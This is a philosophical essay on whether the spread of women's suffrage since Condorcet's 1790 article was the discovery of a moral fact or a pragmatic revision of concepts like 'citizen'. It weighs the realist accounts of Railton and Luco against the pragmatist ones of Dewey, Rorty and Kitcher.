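# Discovery of moral facts or revision of moral concepts: women's suffrage as a test case

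## The question and the history behind it

In 1790 hardly anyone in public life thought women were entitled to vote in political elections, and today hardly anyone denies that they are. Philosophers who write about moral progress disagree about what sort of change this was. Some think people discovered a moral truth that had held all along. Others think people revised their ideas of equality and citizenship because the old ones had come to serve them badly, and that there was no moral truth to discover.

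On 3 July 1790 the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician turned politician in the French Revolution, published *On the Admission of Women to the Rights of Citizenship*, a short article asking that women be given political rights. In it he accused the philosophers and legislators of his day of proclaiming equal rights while forgetting twelve million women. The article caused a sensation and a few like-minded writers joined in, but the campaign was short and failed. Seven years later Charles James Fox, who led the opposition in the British House of Commons and favoured reform of Parliament, told the House that votes for women had never occurred to even "the most absurd theorists". His words survive in *Woman Suffrage in 1797*, a later newspaper reprint from the speech. His reason was that women depended on men and so would vote as men wished.

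Fox was wrong, since Condorcet had argued for exactly this in print, but his remark describes opinion among British politicians fairly well. The historian Robin Eagles (2018), in *'A public phenomenon... impossible to explain'*, examined the best-known reformers of the period and found that John Wilkes, the Duke of Richmond and William Pitt never proposed votes for women. Richmond had proposed a bill for manhood suffrage in 1780. Even Mary Wollstonecraft, whose *Vindication* of 1792 directly attacked the inequality of the sexes, mentioned the franchise only indirectly.

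In YouGov's *Voting Rights* (2025), a survey of 1,102 adult US citizens, 95% said women should be allowed to vote in national elections and 3% said they should not. On the same question about men, 96% said yes and 1% said no.

The evidence is weaker for the earlier end of this comparison. Nobody polled the French or the British in the 1790s, so we have only the opinions of people who made speeches or published. Most people had no vote at the time, including many men. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Feminism*, the French constitution of 1791 gave full political rights to about 61% of men, or 15% of the population. The idea that every adult should vote was itself new, and Condorcet had only recently given up his preference for a property test. Still, we need to explain why most radicals who were ready to enfranchise every man did not think of women at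 all.

### Facts, concepts and what words cover

A moral fact is something that makes a moral judgement true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) illustrates the idea with two claims, that Nyx is a black cat and that Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise. The first is true if Nyx really is a black cat. People who believe in moral facts think the second is likewise true if Nigel really has the obligation.

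A moral concept, such as "fair" or "cruel", is an idea that people use to sort actions, people or arrangements morally. Children dividing a cake have the concept of a fair share, even while they argue over whether the birthday girl may have a bigger piece.

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. When a country lowers its age of majority from 21 to 18, the extension of "adult" in its law grows to include people aged 18 to 20. "Citizen" also once had a narrower extension. In the *Encyclopédie*, a French reference work of the mid-eighteenth century, the editor Denis Diderot explained that people applied the word *citoyen* to women, young children and servants only as members of a citizen's family, and that these groups were not really citizens in the strict sense.

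The last term is stance-independence. A fact is stance-independent if it holds whatever any person or society thinks, feels or agrees to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond. It is made of carbon even if everyone believes otherwise, but its value of $1,000 depends on us, because it would be worth less if we all thought it worth less. In this report, moral realism is the view that some moral facts are stance-independent and that we can know some of them. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, illustrated the idea by saying that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe that way. Some philosophers use "moral realism" more loosely, for the view that some moral claims are true.

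The philosopher Terence Cuneo defines a "stance" as an attitude that someone actually has or would have in other circumstances. So if women's suffrage is just solely because everyone would agree to it after a full and fair discussion, its justice still depends on a hypothetical stance.

The proposed stance-independent fact is that women have a claim to political equality with men, whatever form politics takes. This claim is more general than a right to vote, so it doesn't require voting itself to exist independently of people. Elections are a human invention, and a society without them can neither grant nor deny anyone the vote.

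### Two readings of the change

On the discovery reading, women's claim to political equality was already a moral fact before people discovered it. Fox and his listeners were therefore mistaken about justice, even though they agreed with one another, much as a jeweller can be mistaken about what a diamond is made of.

On the revision reading, people reshaped their moral concepts and practices to meet needs, not to match a prior moral fact. They came to notice how it harmed women to live under laws they had no hand in making, and in response they changed what they meant by "citizen" and "equal". Fox's generation may well have overlooked women's real needs, but on this reading there was no moral truth beyond those needs that it failed to see.

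Diderot's remark about citizens shows how the discovery and revision readings differ. It was probably an accurate report of how educated Frenchmen used the word. Defenders of the discovery reading will say that this usage was itself mistaken, because it left out people who had the same claim to be included. Those who favor the revision reading will say that the word covered only the people its users applied it to, that this limit later proved harmful, and that people then had good reason to change it.

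The opposition between discovery and revision is part of a wider debate about moral progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* contrasts a realist model, in which moral progress means discovering objective moral truths, with a pragmatist model, in which it means solving problems that arise when people live together. Philip Kitcher, the best-known defender of the pragmatist model, calls such progress "progress from" rather than "progress to". People measure it by the problems they have left behind because they have no fixed goal to measure it against.

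The answer need not be the same for every moral change. Thomas Nagel, a realist, thinks that the end of slavery was a recognition of reasons that had always existed, but that freedom of religion and expression rest on ideas about the individual and the state that people under feudalism could not have grasped, however well they reasoned. Women's suffrage doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the demand for equal treatment looks like the first kind of case, while the idea that a government needs the votes of its individual subjects looks more like the second.

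### An improvement of what kind?

Both readings are compatible with the change being for the better. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives women's equal vote in most democracies as a leading example of moral progress. It claims only that things are better in this respect than they were in the early twentieth century, so someone can agree and still think a good deal remains wrong between men and women. The post also treats very wide agreement on a moral judgement as good evidence for it, though a strong enough argument could outweigh that evidence.

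The dispute is about what made women's suffrage an improvement. On the discovery reading, beliefs and laws came to fit the moral facts better, while on the revision reading, people got better at dealing with a problem in their common life. Realists often suspect that the revision reading isn't entitled to call the change an improvement, because it offers no independent standard for judging one arrangement better than another. Pragmatists answer that people can recognize an improvement without a theory of the ideal, just as a patient can know a fever has gone down without a theory of perfect health.

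The difference between the two readings is clearest in a hypothetical case. Suppose that no society had ever enfranchised women, and that everyone, women included, had remained content with this. On the discovery reading, women would still have had the same claim to the vote, and everyone would have been wrong. The revision reading gives a less direct answer, because Kitcher starts from situations that somebody resents, and here nobody does. But for Kitcher a good solution is one that everyone affected would endorse in an ideal conversation, with full information and mutual sympathy, and one could argue that women who knew more would have objected. The two readings can then agree that something was wrong, but they still differ over what makes it wrong, because the pragmatist's answer depends on a hypothetical stance of the kind Cuneo describes. The case is also less far-fetched than it sounds,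 since Condorcet began his article by observing that habit can bring people to the point where those who have lost their rights no longer think of reclaiming them.

### Beliefs, concepts and laws

The change to women's suffrage involved changes in belief, concept and law, which need not happen together. A belief changes when a man who thought women should not vote comes to think they should. He may change his mind only because he has dropped a false idea about women's abilities, so there is a third possibility besides moral discovery and conceptual revision, that moral principles stayed the same and only factual beliefs changed. A concept changes when people start to apply it by a different rule, as when "citizen" stops meaning the head of a household and starts to mean any adult member of the state. A law changes when a legislature or a referendum changes it.

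The leaders of revolutionary France declared rights to be universal, which was a large change in how people talked about rights. Yet women's legal position got worse. Under the old monarchy some women had been able to vote on occasion and to act as regents, but the constitution of 1791 classed every woman as a "passive" citizen, without political rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this made sex a constitutional condition of political rights for the first time. After the monarchy fell in 1792, the republic introduced universal suffrage for men but still excluded women. Judged by its election laws, the period was a retreat for women, even though its principles were an advance.

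Philosophers also distinguish "narrow" from "wide" moral progress. Narrow progress involves a change in people's moral attitudes. Wide progress also includes improvements that do not obviously come from such a change, and the Blog of the APA gives falling child mortality as an example. A suffrage law that a party passed purely to win the next election would be progress only in the wide sense. The discovery and revision readings are both mainly about beliefs and concepts, so laws bear on the question only as evidence of what people had come to think.

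### The main dates

| Year | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1790–91 | France | Condorcet, and then the playwright Olympe de Gouges, publish demands for women's political equality |
| 1848 | United States | A convention at Seneca Falls, New York, calls for votes for women |
| 1893 | New Zealand | Women gain the vote in national elections, the first in any self-governing country to do so |
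| 1918 | Britain | Parliament enfranchises women over 30, subject to a property test |
| 1920 | United States | The Nineteenth Amendment forbids denying the vote on account of sex |
| 1928 | Britain | Women gain the vote on the same terms as men |
| 1944 | France | Women gain the vote |
| 1971 | Switzerland | Male voters approve women's suffrage in federal elections |
| 2015 | Saudi Arabia | Women vote for the first time, in municipal elections |

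Most of these dates mark when sex stopped being a bar to voting, but other restrictions often remained. Property tests excluded poorer women. In the American South, poll taxes and literacy tests kept most Black women from voting until the 1960s, and when South Africa extended the vote to women in 1930, it included only white women. The order of the dates is also not a reliable record of who had the idea first. French writers published the earliest demands in the table, but French women got the vote 51 years after women in New Zealand.

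### Why suffrage is a good test, and where it falls short

Arguments about moral progress usually begin with the abolition of slavery, but women's suffrage has some advantages as a test case. The laws have dates, so we can compare what came before and after each one. People on both sides published their reasons at length, so we can check whether they thought they were pointing out a truth, proposing a better arrangement or correcting a mistake about what women could do. The same change also happened in many countries with different religions and forms of government, some in close contact with one another and some much less so.

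The main weakness is that a legal right is not a moral belief. Legislators can vote for a bill they think unjust because it suits their party, and a country can keep an old rule long after most of its people have stopped believing in it. The Swiss date of 1971 is when a majority of the men who voted said yes, so we cannot infer from it when the Swiss as a whole, including the women excluded from that vote, came to think that women should have the vote.

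The written debate over-represents people with the education and connections to get into print, few of whom were women in the eighteenth century. Modern surveys reach ordinary people but seldom ask for their reasons. Someone who thinks women always had a right to vote and someone who thinks votes for women are a sensible modern arrangement would both have answered yes to YouGov.

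## The case for discovery

Anyone who thinks women already had a claim to political equality when Fox spoke in 1797 must explain what made the claim true while almost everyone ignored it, and how people later found it out. Realists disagree about both. As Geoffrey Sayre-McCord notes in *Moral Realism*, some of them take moral facts to be natural facts that people can discover by empirical enquiry. Others take them to be non-natural and think we know them by rational intuition, that is, by seeing on reflection that a claim is true without inferring it from observation. So the discovery reading has a rationalist version, which starts from a principle about persons, and a naturalist version, which starts from facts about human well-being.

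### A principle about persons

On the rationalist version, basic moral principles are true whatever anyone believes, just as there was no largest prime number before anyone proved this, and would have been none if nobody ever had. People come to know these principles by thinking carefully.

Condorcet's article of 1790 contains an early form of the argument. Men have rights, Condorcet wrote, only because they can feel, can acquire moral ideas and can reason about those ideas, and women can do all of this too. He put the burden of proof on his opponents, who would have to show either that women's natural rights differ from men's or that women are unable to exercise them. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

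1. Everyone who can feel, acquire moral ideas and reason about them has a claim to political equality.
2. Only an inability to exercise political rights can cancel this claim.
3. Women can feel, acquire moral ideas and reason about them.
4. Women are able to exercise political rights.
5. Therefore women have a claim to political equality.

The premises about women's abilities (3 and 4) were as true in 1790 as they are now. The other two are moral principles, and if they hold at all times, the conclusion also held in 1790. A man who accepted both principles and opposed votes for women only because he thought women incapable was making a factual mistake, so his later change of mind fits the factual-correction reading better. The discovery reading is right only if at least some people missed one of the moral principles or never noticed that it applied to women.

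Condorcet thought that either no human being has true rights or all have the same ones, but an opponent could reply, without contradicting himself, that being male is part of what gives a person political rights. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, recounts a dispute about this kind of reply. Peter Singer held in 1981 that any rational being can come to see its own interests as no more important than the similar interests of others, though he rejected the idea of an objective moral reality. Michael Huemer objected that there is nothing illogical in caring only about one's own tribe. The principle of equal consideration must then be a substantive moral claim, and anyone who thinks that reason reveals it is a rationalist, whether or not he admits it. Singer later accepted that there are objective moral truths. If Huemer is right, a rationalist has to say that the man who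 reserves rights for males fails to see a moral truth, not that he makes a logical error.

Consistency may still matter more than this suggests. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), points out that people usually base moral status on some feature, such as reason or autonomy, and then learn that outsiders have it too. A man who says that men may vote because they are rational has to accept that rational women may vote too, or look for another reason. Sauer quotes William FitzPatrick, who gives a similar account of racist voting laws. FitzPatrick thinks we discover that these laws are evil partly by learning that race has no bearing on responsible voting, and partly by reflecting on what it is for people to live well. Moral discovery and factual correction are hard to separate in such cases, because the new information matters only to someone who already sees what it is relevant to.

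Huemer suggests how such a truth could spread, as part of a larger argument about the worldwide rise of liberal values. On his account, everyone's moral beliefs start out heavily biased, but a few people in each generation are less biased than the rest. These people tend to become leaders, scholars and preachers, so their views gain ground, and society gets closer to the truth as it loses its bias. Condorcet fits this description fairly well. But Fox, who was also an influential reformer with a good mind, took the opposite view, so talent and position were clearly not enough to make someone support women's suffrage.

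Rehren and Blunden, in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They distinguish evidence that reasoning changes moral beliefs in general from attempts to explain particular historical changes by it. Condorcet reasoned his way to women's equality, but millions of others may have come to believe in it some other way. I think most rationalists would say the discovery reading can survive this, because astronomers discovered that the earth goes round the sun even though most people believe it on the word of a teacher.

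A harder problem is that non-natural facts cause nothing, so they can't have caused anyone's belief in women's equality, whereas moral attitudes do shift with schooling, wealth and social life. Unless these influences are connected with the moral facts, it would be luck if they led us to the truth, and if they are connected, the rationalist has to explain how. Rationalists usually answer that numbers cause nothing either, yet mathematicians learn about them by reasoning. But mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, and moral philosophers have no comparable agreement.

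### Facts about well-being

Naturalist realists, as Isserow (2023) describes them in *Naturalizing Moral Naturalism*, see ethics as continuous with the empirical sciences and moral facts as ready for empirical investigation. On this view, the justice of a law depends on how it affects the people under it, and it has those effects whether or not anyone notices them.

Peter Railton gave an influential account of this kind in *Moral Realism* (1986). He begins with an individual's objective interests, meaning what is in fact good for her, which may differ from what she wants. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk, though milk makes him worse. By chance he tries 7-Up and recovers. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he feels ill, without knowing why they help. Trial and error has brought his wants closer to his interests, and Railton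 counts this as learning.

Railton proposes a similar standard, social rationality, for societies. An arrangement is morally right to the degree that it approaches what it would be rational to approve of with full and vivid information, counting the interests of everyone affected equally. On this view, claims about what ought to be are factual claims. If a roof collapses under snow and a builder says the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights instead of two-by-sixes, he is stating a fact about what it takes to hold up that much snow.

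The feedback mechanism starts when a social arrangement gives much less weight to one group's interests than to others', which creates a potential for discontent. This potential may lie dormant for a long time because upbringing has kept the group's members from wanting what would be good for them, or because they are too scattered to organise or face overwhelming repression. It becomes open discontent when circumstances change, for instance when the members gain new experiences or resources, or stop believing that change is impossible. They and their allies then press for more recognition of their interests. If they succeed, the society's norms move closer to social rationality. Railton's examples include the movements against restrictions on suffrage and rebellions against the feudal estates.

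This counts as discovery because the injustice exists before anyone believes it does. Railton imagines a society whose members all believe it is just, although it neglects the interests of some of them. Alienation and low morale can develop well before anyone starts to think the society is unjust, and they help explain why some people eventually do. Railton could therefore say that a world in which nobody had ever questioned women's exclusion was still unjust, provided the exclusion set back women's interests.

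Railton's definition of rightness mentions what it would be rational to approve of. This resembles one of Cuneo's hypothetical stances, but the approval matters little, because Railton treats the definition as equivalent to one about how well an arrangement realises what is good for the people affected. Those people's interests wouldn't exist without them, but they can't change their interests just by thinking differently about them, any more than they can change their weight that way.

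Critics reply that moral terms add nothing to the explanation. Neglected interests explain discontent and discontent explains pressure, so a historian could tell the whole story without saying that the neglect was wrong. Railton answers with a comparison to valence, the chemist's measure of how atoms combine. Physicists can explain valence by the structure of the atom, and nobody concludes that valence doesn't exist. This is a good reply to the worry that a moral fact can't also be a natural one, but it doesn't explain why everyone's interests should count equally. The pressure a group can exert depends on its strength as well as on how badly others treat it, and Railton admits that the same mechanism can exclude some interests while including others. Men who stood to lose their monopoly on lawmaking also had interests and could press for them. The mechanism doesn't establish the principle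 of equal weight, which one already needs in order to call the women's pressure moral learning and the men's pressure resistance to it.

In *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, Luco (2019) defends a related view, the Naturalist-Realist Hypothesis, and lists the rise of gender equality among the changes that seem morally progressive. On his account, objective moral facts are natural facts about the impartial promotion of well-being in a population whose members face a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each person does best by seeking their own advantage, but everyone does worse if all do so. Fishermen who share a lake, for example, each gain by taking more fish, but all lose when the stock collapses. "Impartial" means that nobody's well-being counts for more than anyone else's.

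This applies to suffrage if we treat lawmaking as the dilemma. Each group gains by shifting burdens on to the others, but all lose if every group tries. Where only men vote, they can shift burdens on to women with little political risk. If a wider franchise would restrain them and serve the population better, counting everyone's well-being equally, then this was a fact about the society before anyone campaigned for votes for women. Luco goes further and argues that moral facts are a plausible cause of some progressive changes, which he thinks fits research on the evolution of moral thinking and on mass political movements. His claim covers only some changes, so whether injustice helped to bring about women's suffrage remains a question for historians.

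Both naturalist accounts make women's claim to the vote depend on the effects of excluding them. If exclusion from politics did women no harm in some society, Railton and Luco would have no grounds for calling it unjust, whereas Condorcet's argument would still apply. Such a society may never have existed. The naturalist version has an advantage over the rationalist one, because harm to women can affect what people come to believe.

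Kitcher's account is much closer to the revision reading, since both start from people's unmet needs. Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, points out that one of Kitcher's criteria excludes only non-naturalist realists, because they rely on knowledge independent of experience. Kitcher needs a separate argument against naturalists who think that moral facts explain our moral judgements.

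### From progress to moral facts

Some realists think they can argue for moral facts more directly. They reason that if things got better when women gained the vote, there must be a standard by which they got better, and if that standard is more than our current opinion, it must rest on moral facts. Sauer calls the bare version the Simple Argument: there is moral progress, moral progress requires moral facts, and so there are moral facts.

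Few people would deny that women's suffrage was progress. Some theorists worry that singling out concrete improvements encourages colonial ways of thinking, but *Trust the Process* (2025) defends the practice as not inherently objectionable. The claim that such progress "requires" moral facts could mean that those facts helped to cause it, as Luco thinks, or only that we can't make sense of a change as an improvement without them. Sauer rejects even the second, weaker claim, which is easier for the realist to defend. He observes that wheels have improved enormously since prehistory by serving their function better, not by becoming more true. Morality also has a function, which is at least partly to help people cooperate.

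The comparison is harder to apply to suffrage, because the purpose of morality is less obvious than the purpose of a wheel. If morality is for cooperation or social peace, a society with rigid roles for men and women might do very well by that measure. Catherine Wilson has raised this objection against Kitcher, and Sauer concedes that it is unclear how much of moral progress an appeal to function can explain. But he doesn't need to explain all of it. The Simple Argument fails unless improvement has to involve moral facts, and the wheel example shows that improvement in general need not mean getting closer to the truth, so a realist would have to show that moral improvement is different.

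Albersmeier considers two ways of doing that. One is a transcendental argument, which starts from something the sceptic already accepts and tries to show that it would be impossible unless the disputed conclusion were true. The sceptic accepts that women's suffrage looks like progress, so the realist would have to show that it couldn't look like progress unless there were objective moral facts. That is hard to believe, since appearances can mislead. If the realist starts instead from the claim that suffrage was an improvement by an objective standard, the sceptic won't accept it.

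The other way is to argue that moral facts best explain moral progress. Hilary Putnam defended realism about science similarly, arguing that any other view makes the success of science a miracle. But moral progress has competing explanations. Kitcher would say that people came to agree on the new rules because those rules worked better. Choosing between his explanation and the realist's takes historical evidence, so this is not a quick way to establish discovery.

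Another argument appeals to our own mistakes. Someone who comes to support women's suffrage usually thinks he used to be wrong, not just that his tastes have changed. Nicholas Sturgeon has argued that only a realist can take this thought literally, because only a realist can hold that any of our moral views, including the present ones, might be mistaken. Jesse Prinz, a relativist, answers that we rank our present values above our past ones for the trivial reason that we now hold them. He allows that future values might be better than ours in being more consistent, more stable or a better fit with the facts. But Fox could have said the same about his own values and seen the later reform as a decline, and few supporters of women's suffrage think his verdict would have been as good as theirs. Albersmeier notes, however, that people also mean "really wrong" when they condemn a single action,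 so judgements about progress give the realist no special evidence.

She also doubts that realism helps anyone to justify a judgement of progress, drawing on Melis Erdur. If we learned that an independent moral reality made genocide or slavery right, we still wouldn't accept them, and presumably we shouldn't. Similarly, a campaigner could defend votes for women by citing what women are capable of or how the laws treat them, and adding that stance-independent facts supported her view wouldn't strengthen her argument. Such facts may still exist, but a good case for women's suffrage isn't by itself a case for the discovery reading.

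### Why it took so long

If women's claim to equality was always a fact, it is strange that so many able people missed it. Condorcet's argument requires no special instruments or difficult mathematics. Sauer asks, against Huemer, why the change came only recently when people have been able to reason for a very long time and influential people have long argued against bias. The question is especially awkward for realists, who seem committed to explaining how moral progress is possible. Arruda observes that this burden appears to fall on naturalists in particular.

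Some of the delay has little to do with women, because the idea that every adult should vote was new in the late eighteenth century. Condorcet applied it to women within about a year of the French declaration of rights in 1789. That leaves the 154 years between his article and the vote for French women to explain. Sauer thinks moral philosophers made their supposed discoveries, including gender equality, at about the same time as everyone else or drew on insights that ordinary people already had. Condorcet is a partial exception, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his advocacy of women's rights exceptional even for an enlightened thinker.

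Realists usually explain the delay in recognizing women's claim to the vote by men's interests, habit and women's exclusion from the inquiry. These explanations are useful only if we can support them without assuming that women had that claim. Saying that people missed it because they were biased explains nothing if our only evidence of the bias is that they missed it.

Interest passes this test fairly easily. We distrust a judge who owns shares in one of the companies before him, even before we know which company ought to win. Railton expects that prevailing moral views are unlikely to treat everyone's interests fairly where conflicts of interest are large and one side holds most of the power. But a man with a stake in a question may still be right about it, and women had a stake in the opposite answer. Selfishness alone also can't explain why radicals who wanted to enfranchise every man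 excluded women, since they were ready to share power with millions of other men.

Habit better explains the inconsistency Condorcet described. The men he accused of forgetting women had appealed to equal rights on behalf of just three or four hundred men who had lost theirs to an absurd prejudice. His evidence doesn't assume his conclusion, since it only compares what the same people said about different groups. It shows that their thinking was inconsistent, but they could have fixed that by giving up universal rights altogether. Habit also sustains both true and false beliefs, so knowing that a belief persists through habit doesn't show whether it is true.

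The exclusion of women from the inquiry is the explanation that depends least on already accepting the conclusion. Railton holds that people are ordinarily better judges of their own interests than others are. Even an opponent of women's suffrage could agree that an inquiry into how the laws affect women is a bad one if hardly any women take part. This explanation fits the naturalist version well, because women had evidence that men lacked. It helps the rationalist less, since any man could in principle have followed Condorcet's reasoning. It also doesn't explain why men gave women's interests less weight, only why they knew little about them.

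Realists also need to be careful about women who didn't want the vote. Railton is surely right that upbringing can stop people from wanting what is good for them. But if a realist treats some women's demands for the vote as evidence of injustice, and explains other women's contentment as a product of their upbringing, then nothing any woman says can count against the theory. To avoid this, a realist has to find signs of harm that don't depend on what women thought about voting, such as the effects of particular laws on their lives.

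Railton offers something closer to a test. He expects rules against violence, theft and promise-breaking to develop early, because almost anyone can harm anyone else in these ways and the benefits of restraint are easy to see. He expects slavery and inequality between the sexes to last much longer, because one side has far more power to harm the other and the losses are harder to see. This prediction rests on general conditions, not on a prior verdict about suffrage, and the broad course of history fits it. But Railton calls his account sketchy and one-sided, and concedes that it can't distinguish his theory of rightness from close rivals. Pragmatists could also predict this order by arguing that people solve the easier problems of living together first.

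The same suspicions apply to present opinion. Railton says that we should question even a firmly held moral intuition if nothing in its origins would have pushed it towards social rationality. Most of the 95% of Americans who support votes for women grew up with the practice, and politicians who need women's votes have an obvious interest in praising it. But women helped form today's view, which gives it a clear advantage over that of Fox's House of Commons. Pragmatists value that as much as realists do, because they too think a solution is better when the people it affects have had a say in it.

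## The case for revision

Defenders of the revision reading have to explain how people could improve concepts such as "citizen" and "equal" without a moral fact for the new usage to match. A nonmoral example makes this easier to understand. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, because astronomers had found other bodies much like Pluto and needed a way to classify them all. These discoveries prompted the new definition, but no observation could have determined how to use the word. Astronomers chose a definition because it was useful, and they could have chosen a worse one.

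Pragmatists think moral concepts can improve in a similar way. But astronomers broadly agree on what they want from the word "planet", whereas men and women in 1790 may have wanted quite different things from the word "citizen".

### Dewey and the start of inquiry

The American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that moral inquiry starts when people's habits stop working for them. Fuerstein (2025) describes the process in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*. People pursue their aims mostly out of habit. When economic and technical change makes some of these habits frustrating, people feel that something is wrong, think about it, and propose some rearrangement of their aims. The proposal is a hypothesis, which they test by seeing whether life goes better when they act on it.

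Fuerstein uses the term "deep satisfaction" for the kind of contentment Dewey counted as success, which depends on careful thought, good information and sympathy with other people. A husband who is happy with the marriage laws only because he has never asked his wife about them doesn't have it.

Fuerstein applies the model to women's rights in the twentieth century. As cities grew and more jobs opened to women, more of them could make plans of their own, and the old arrangements left them frustrated. They discussed this in terms of ideals their societies already had, such as fairness, while social movements gave them new ways to describe what was wrong. Their wishes developed as they argued about them. Institutions then changed, men's behaviour changed to some extent, and some of the frustration went away.

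Nobody had to know in advance where this would end. A woman who at first wants only to keep her own wages may find that she needs a say in the law of property, and once she can vote she may want to sit in parliament. But the model fits the spread of the demand for the vote better than its beginning. Condorcet wrote before factories and offices had changed most women's lives, and the problem he pointed out was an inconsistency in other men's principles, not a frustrated wish.

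### Rorty on demands that sound crazy

People can suffer from an arrangement and still have no accepted way of saying so. Richard Rorty's *Feminism and Pragmatism* (1990), a lecture at the University of Michigan, is about this problem. Rorty divides moral philosophers into universalists and historicists. Universalists, who follow Kant and are typically realists, assume that people already have the language they need to state any important moral truth and make it plausible, if they think hard enough. Historicists, among whom Rorty counts Hegel, Dewey and the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, believe that moral progress depends on enlarging "logical space", Rorty's term for the range of things people can say and still be taken seriously.

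A demand from outside this space sounds crazy. The people in charge usually control the common language, and in that language a woman who calls herself oppressed may sound mad even to herself. She can't argue her way out, because her premises will sound as mad as her conclusion. Rorty takes from MacKinnon the example of a court that let prisons refuse to hire women as guards because women were so vulnerable to rape. The court treated this vulnerability as part of being a woman. On Rorty's view, people can't recognise that such a belief is an assumption until somebody has made the opposite sound plausible.

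People enlarge logical space partly by using familiar words in ways that at first seem wrong. If a new usage catches on, people begin to feel differently about what it describes and become angry about things they used to accept. Rorty explains this with John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our moral principles and our reactions to particular cases until they fit together. He thinks feminists are changing the reactions themselves, which gives the principles new data to fit. He also accepts that a new usage may cause people to change their beliefs without giving them a reason to.

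One person can rarely do this alone. Someone who talks in a way nobody else does can't tell whether she is "a heroine or a maniac", so she needs a group that talks the same way. Rorty's examples include the early Christians and the working men who met to discuss Tom Paine's pamphlets. If the group lasts, schools may adopt its language, and later generations will forget that it ever sounded strange. The suffrage societies of the nineteenth century seem to fit this description, though Rorty says he knows too little about the history of feminism to date the change.

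Fox's remark about "the most absurd theorists" supports part of this account. Rorty adds that even revolutionary men thought Olympe de Gouges was crazy when she claimed the rights of man for women, and that Canada's Supreme Court refused in the 1920s to count women as "persons" who could become senators. But de Gouges and Condorcet stated the demand in the ordinary political language of their day. Rorty also says that de Gouges and Wollstonecraft saw feminism as universalists do, as a matter of rights that people can already describe but nobody has yet granted. So the words were available in 1790, but it was hard to get people to take them seriously. A realist can accept all this and reply that Copernicus also sounded crazy to many sensible people.

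Rorty departs furthest from the discovery reading in his account of women before the change. He thinks being a full person is a matter of degree and depends on how the available language allows people to describe themselves. He cites the poet Adrienne Rich, who recalled that as a girl she was split between the self who wrote poems and the self who was to be defined by her relationships with men. A young man who wrote poems in the generation after Byron could see himself as a hero for it, but Rich had no such role available to her. Rorty concludes that men wronged women in the past mostly by stifling what they could have become, and less by denying them something they already had. He concedes that this puts pragmatists at a disadvantage, because a realist can say that women were always entitled to what they now demand, even if they would once have denied it themselves.

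### Kitcher and the idea of a social technology

Kitcher doubts moral discovery as much as Rorty does, but he explains more fully what makes one moral code better than another. *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher 2012), a summary of his book of the previous year, describes ethics as a social technology. Our ancestors lived in small bands and could respond to one another's wishes, but only to a limited extent. When someone ignored what another member plainly wanted, the band had to spend a lot of time making peace. Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures. People dealt with them by agreeing on rules, at first probably about sharing and not starting fights. He claims only that ethics could have begun this way without anyone discovering a moral truth, and doesn't claim to know that it did.

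A technology can improve without an ideal form to aim at. People built motor vehicles to travel faster, the vehicles created a need for better roads, and the traffic created a need for signals and insurance. Kitcher thinks ethics developed in a similar way. Rules for sharing encouraged a division of labour, which led to new roles and ambitions but also to new inequalities that people then had to deal with.

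Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes Kitcher's opposition to the realist model of moral progress, which he calls the "Discovery View". His main argument is historical. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker, wrote out a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman because his employer asked him to. He felt uneasy, but he became sure that slavery was wrong only after long discussions with other Quakers. When Röntgen discovered X-rays, he saw a screen glow, and we can explain how the rays produced the glow. Kitcher finds no comparable explanation for Woolman's unease, since thousands of others did the same kind of thing and noticed nothing. Woolman also couldn't tell from the feeling itself that it was the right one to have. Kitcher thinks Woolman's achievement was to start and sustain a conversation about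 how his community should live.

This argument works less well for women's suffrage. Kitcher says there is no evidence that any moral innovator reached a new insight by following a philosophical procedure such as Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. Condorcet, however, defended his conclusion about women by arguing from a general principle about who has rights. We don't know how he first came to believe that conclusion, so he isn't a clear counterexample, but his article looks much more like reasoning than Woolman's unease does. Kitcher also says that an innovator knows most people disagree with him and so has grounds to doubt his own reasoning. This does apply to Condorcet, but scientists with unpopular theories have the same grounds for doubt and still make discoveries.

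Kitcher keeps the word "true" but defines true moral claims as those that people would retain however long they went on making progress. This reverses the usual approach, which defines progress as the gathering of truths. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that we are likely to see the long-term progress that his definition requires.

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher turned these ideas into a method he calls democratic contractualism. Lane (2023), in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, compares it to a well-run meeting. Somebody raises a complaint, the others decide whether it is urgent, and they then look for a response everyone can accept. This is Kitcher's ideal conversation, in which everyone affected takes part as an equal, is well informed and sympathizes with the others. No real meeting is like this, so people have to work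 out what such a meeting would decide. A change is progress if it would survive an indefinite series of these decisions.

Kitcher sees two main ways real discussions fall short. One is exclusion, where people complain and others ignore them. The other is false consciousness, where people do not complain because they have accepted that certain ways of life are not for them.

### The method applied to the vote

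Kitcher's example is women's roles in general, but his method is easy to apply to the vote. A married woman in England around 1850, whose wages legally belonged to her husband, might object both to that law and to having no say in choosing the people who could change it. She had little chance of success, because only men elected Parliament. She was plainly excluded, and in Kitcher's ideal conversation she could present her complaint herself.

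The others then have to decide whether to take it up. Some husbands will say that they already protect their wives' interests when they vote, which is the covered-interests argument. The wives are present and can say whether this is true of them. The men must also try to see what it is like to obey laws that only other people make. Kitcher calls this "mirroring", and in its extended form each person also considers how everyone else sees the conflict.

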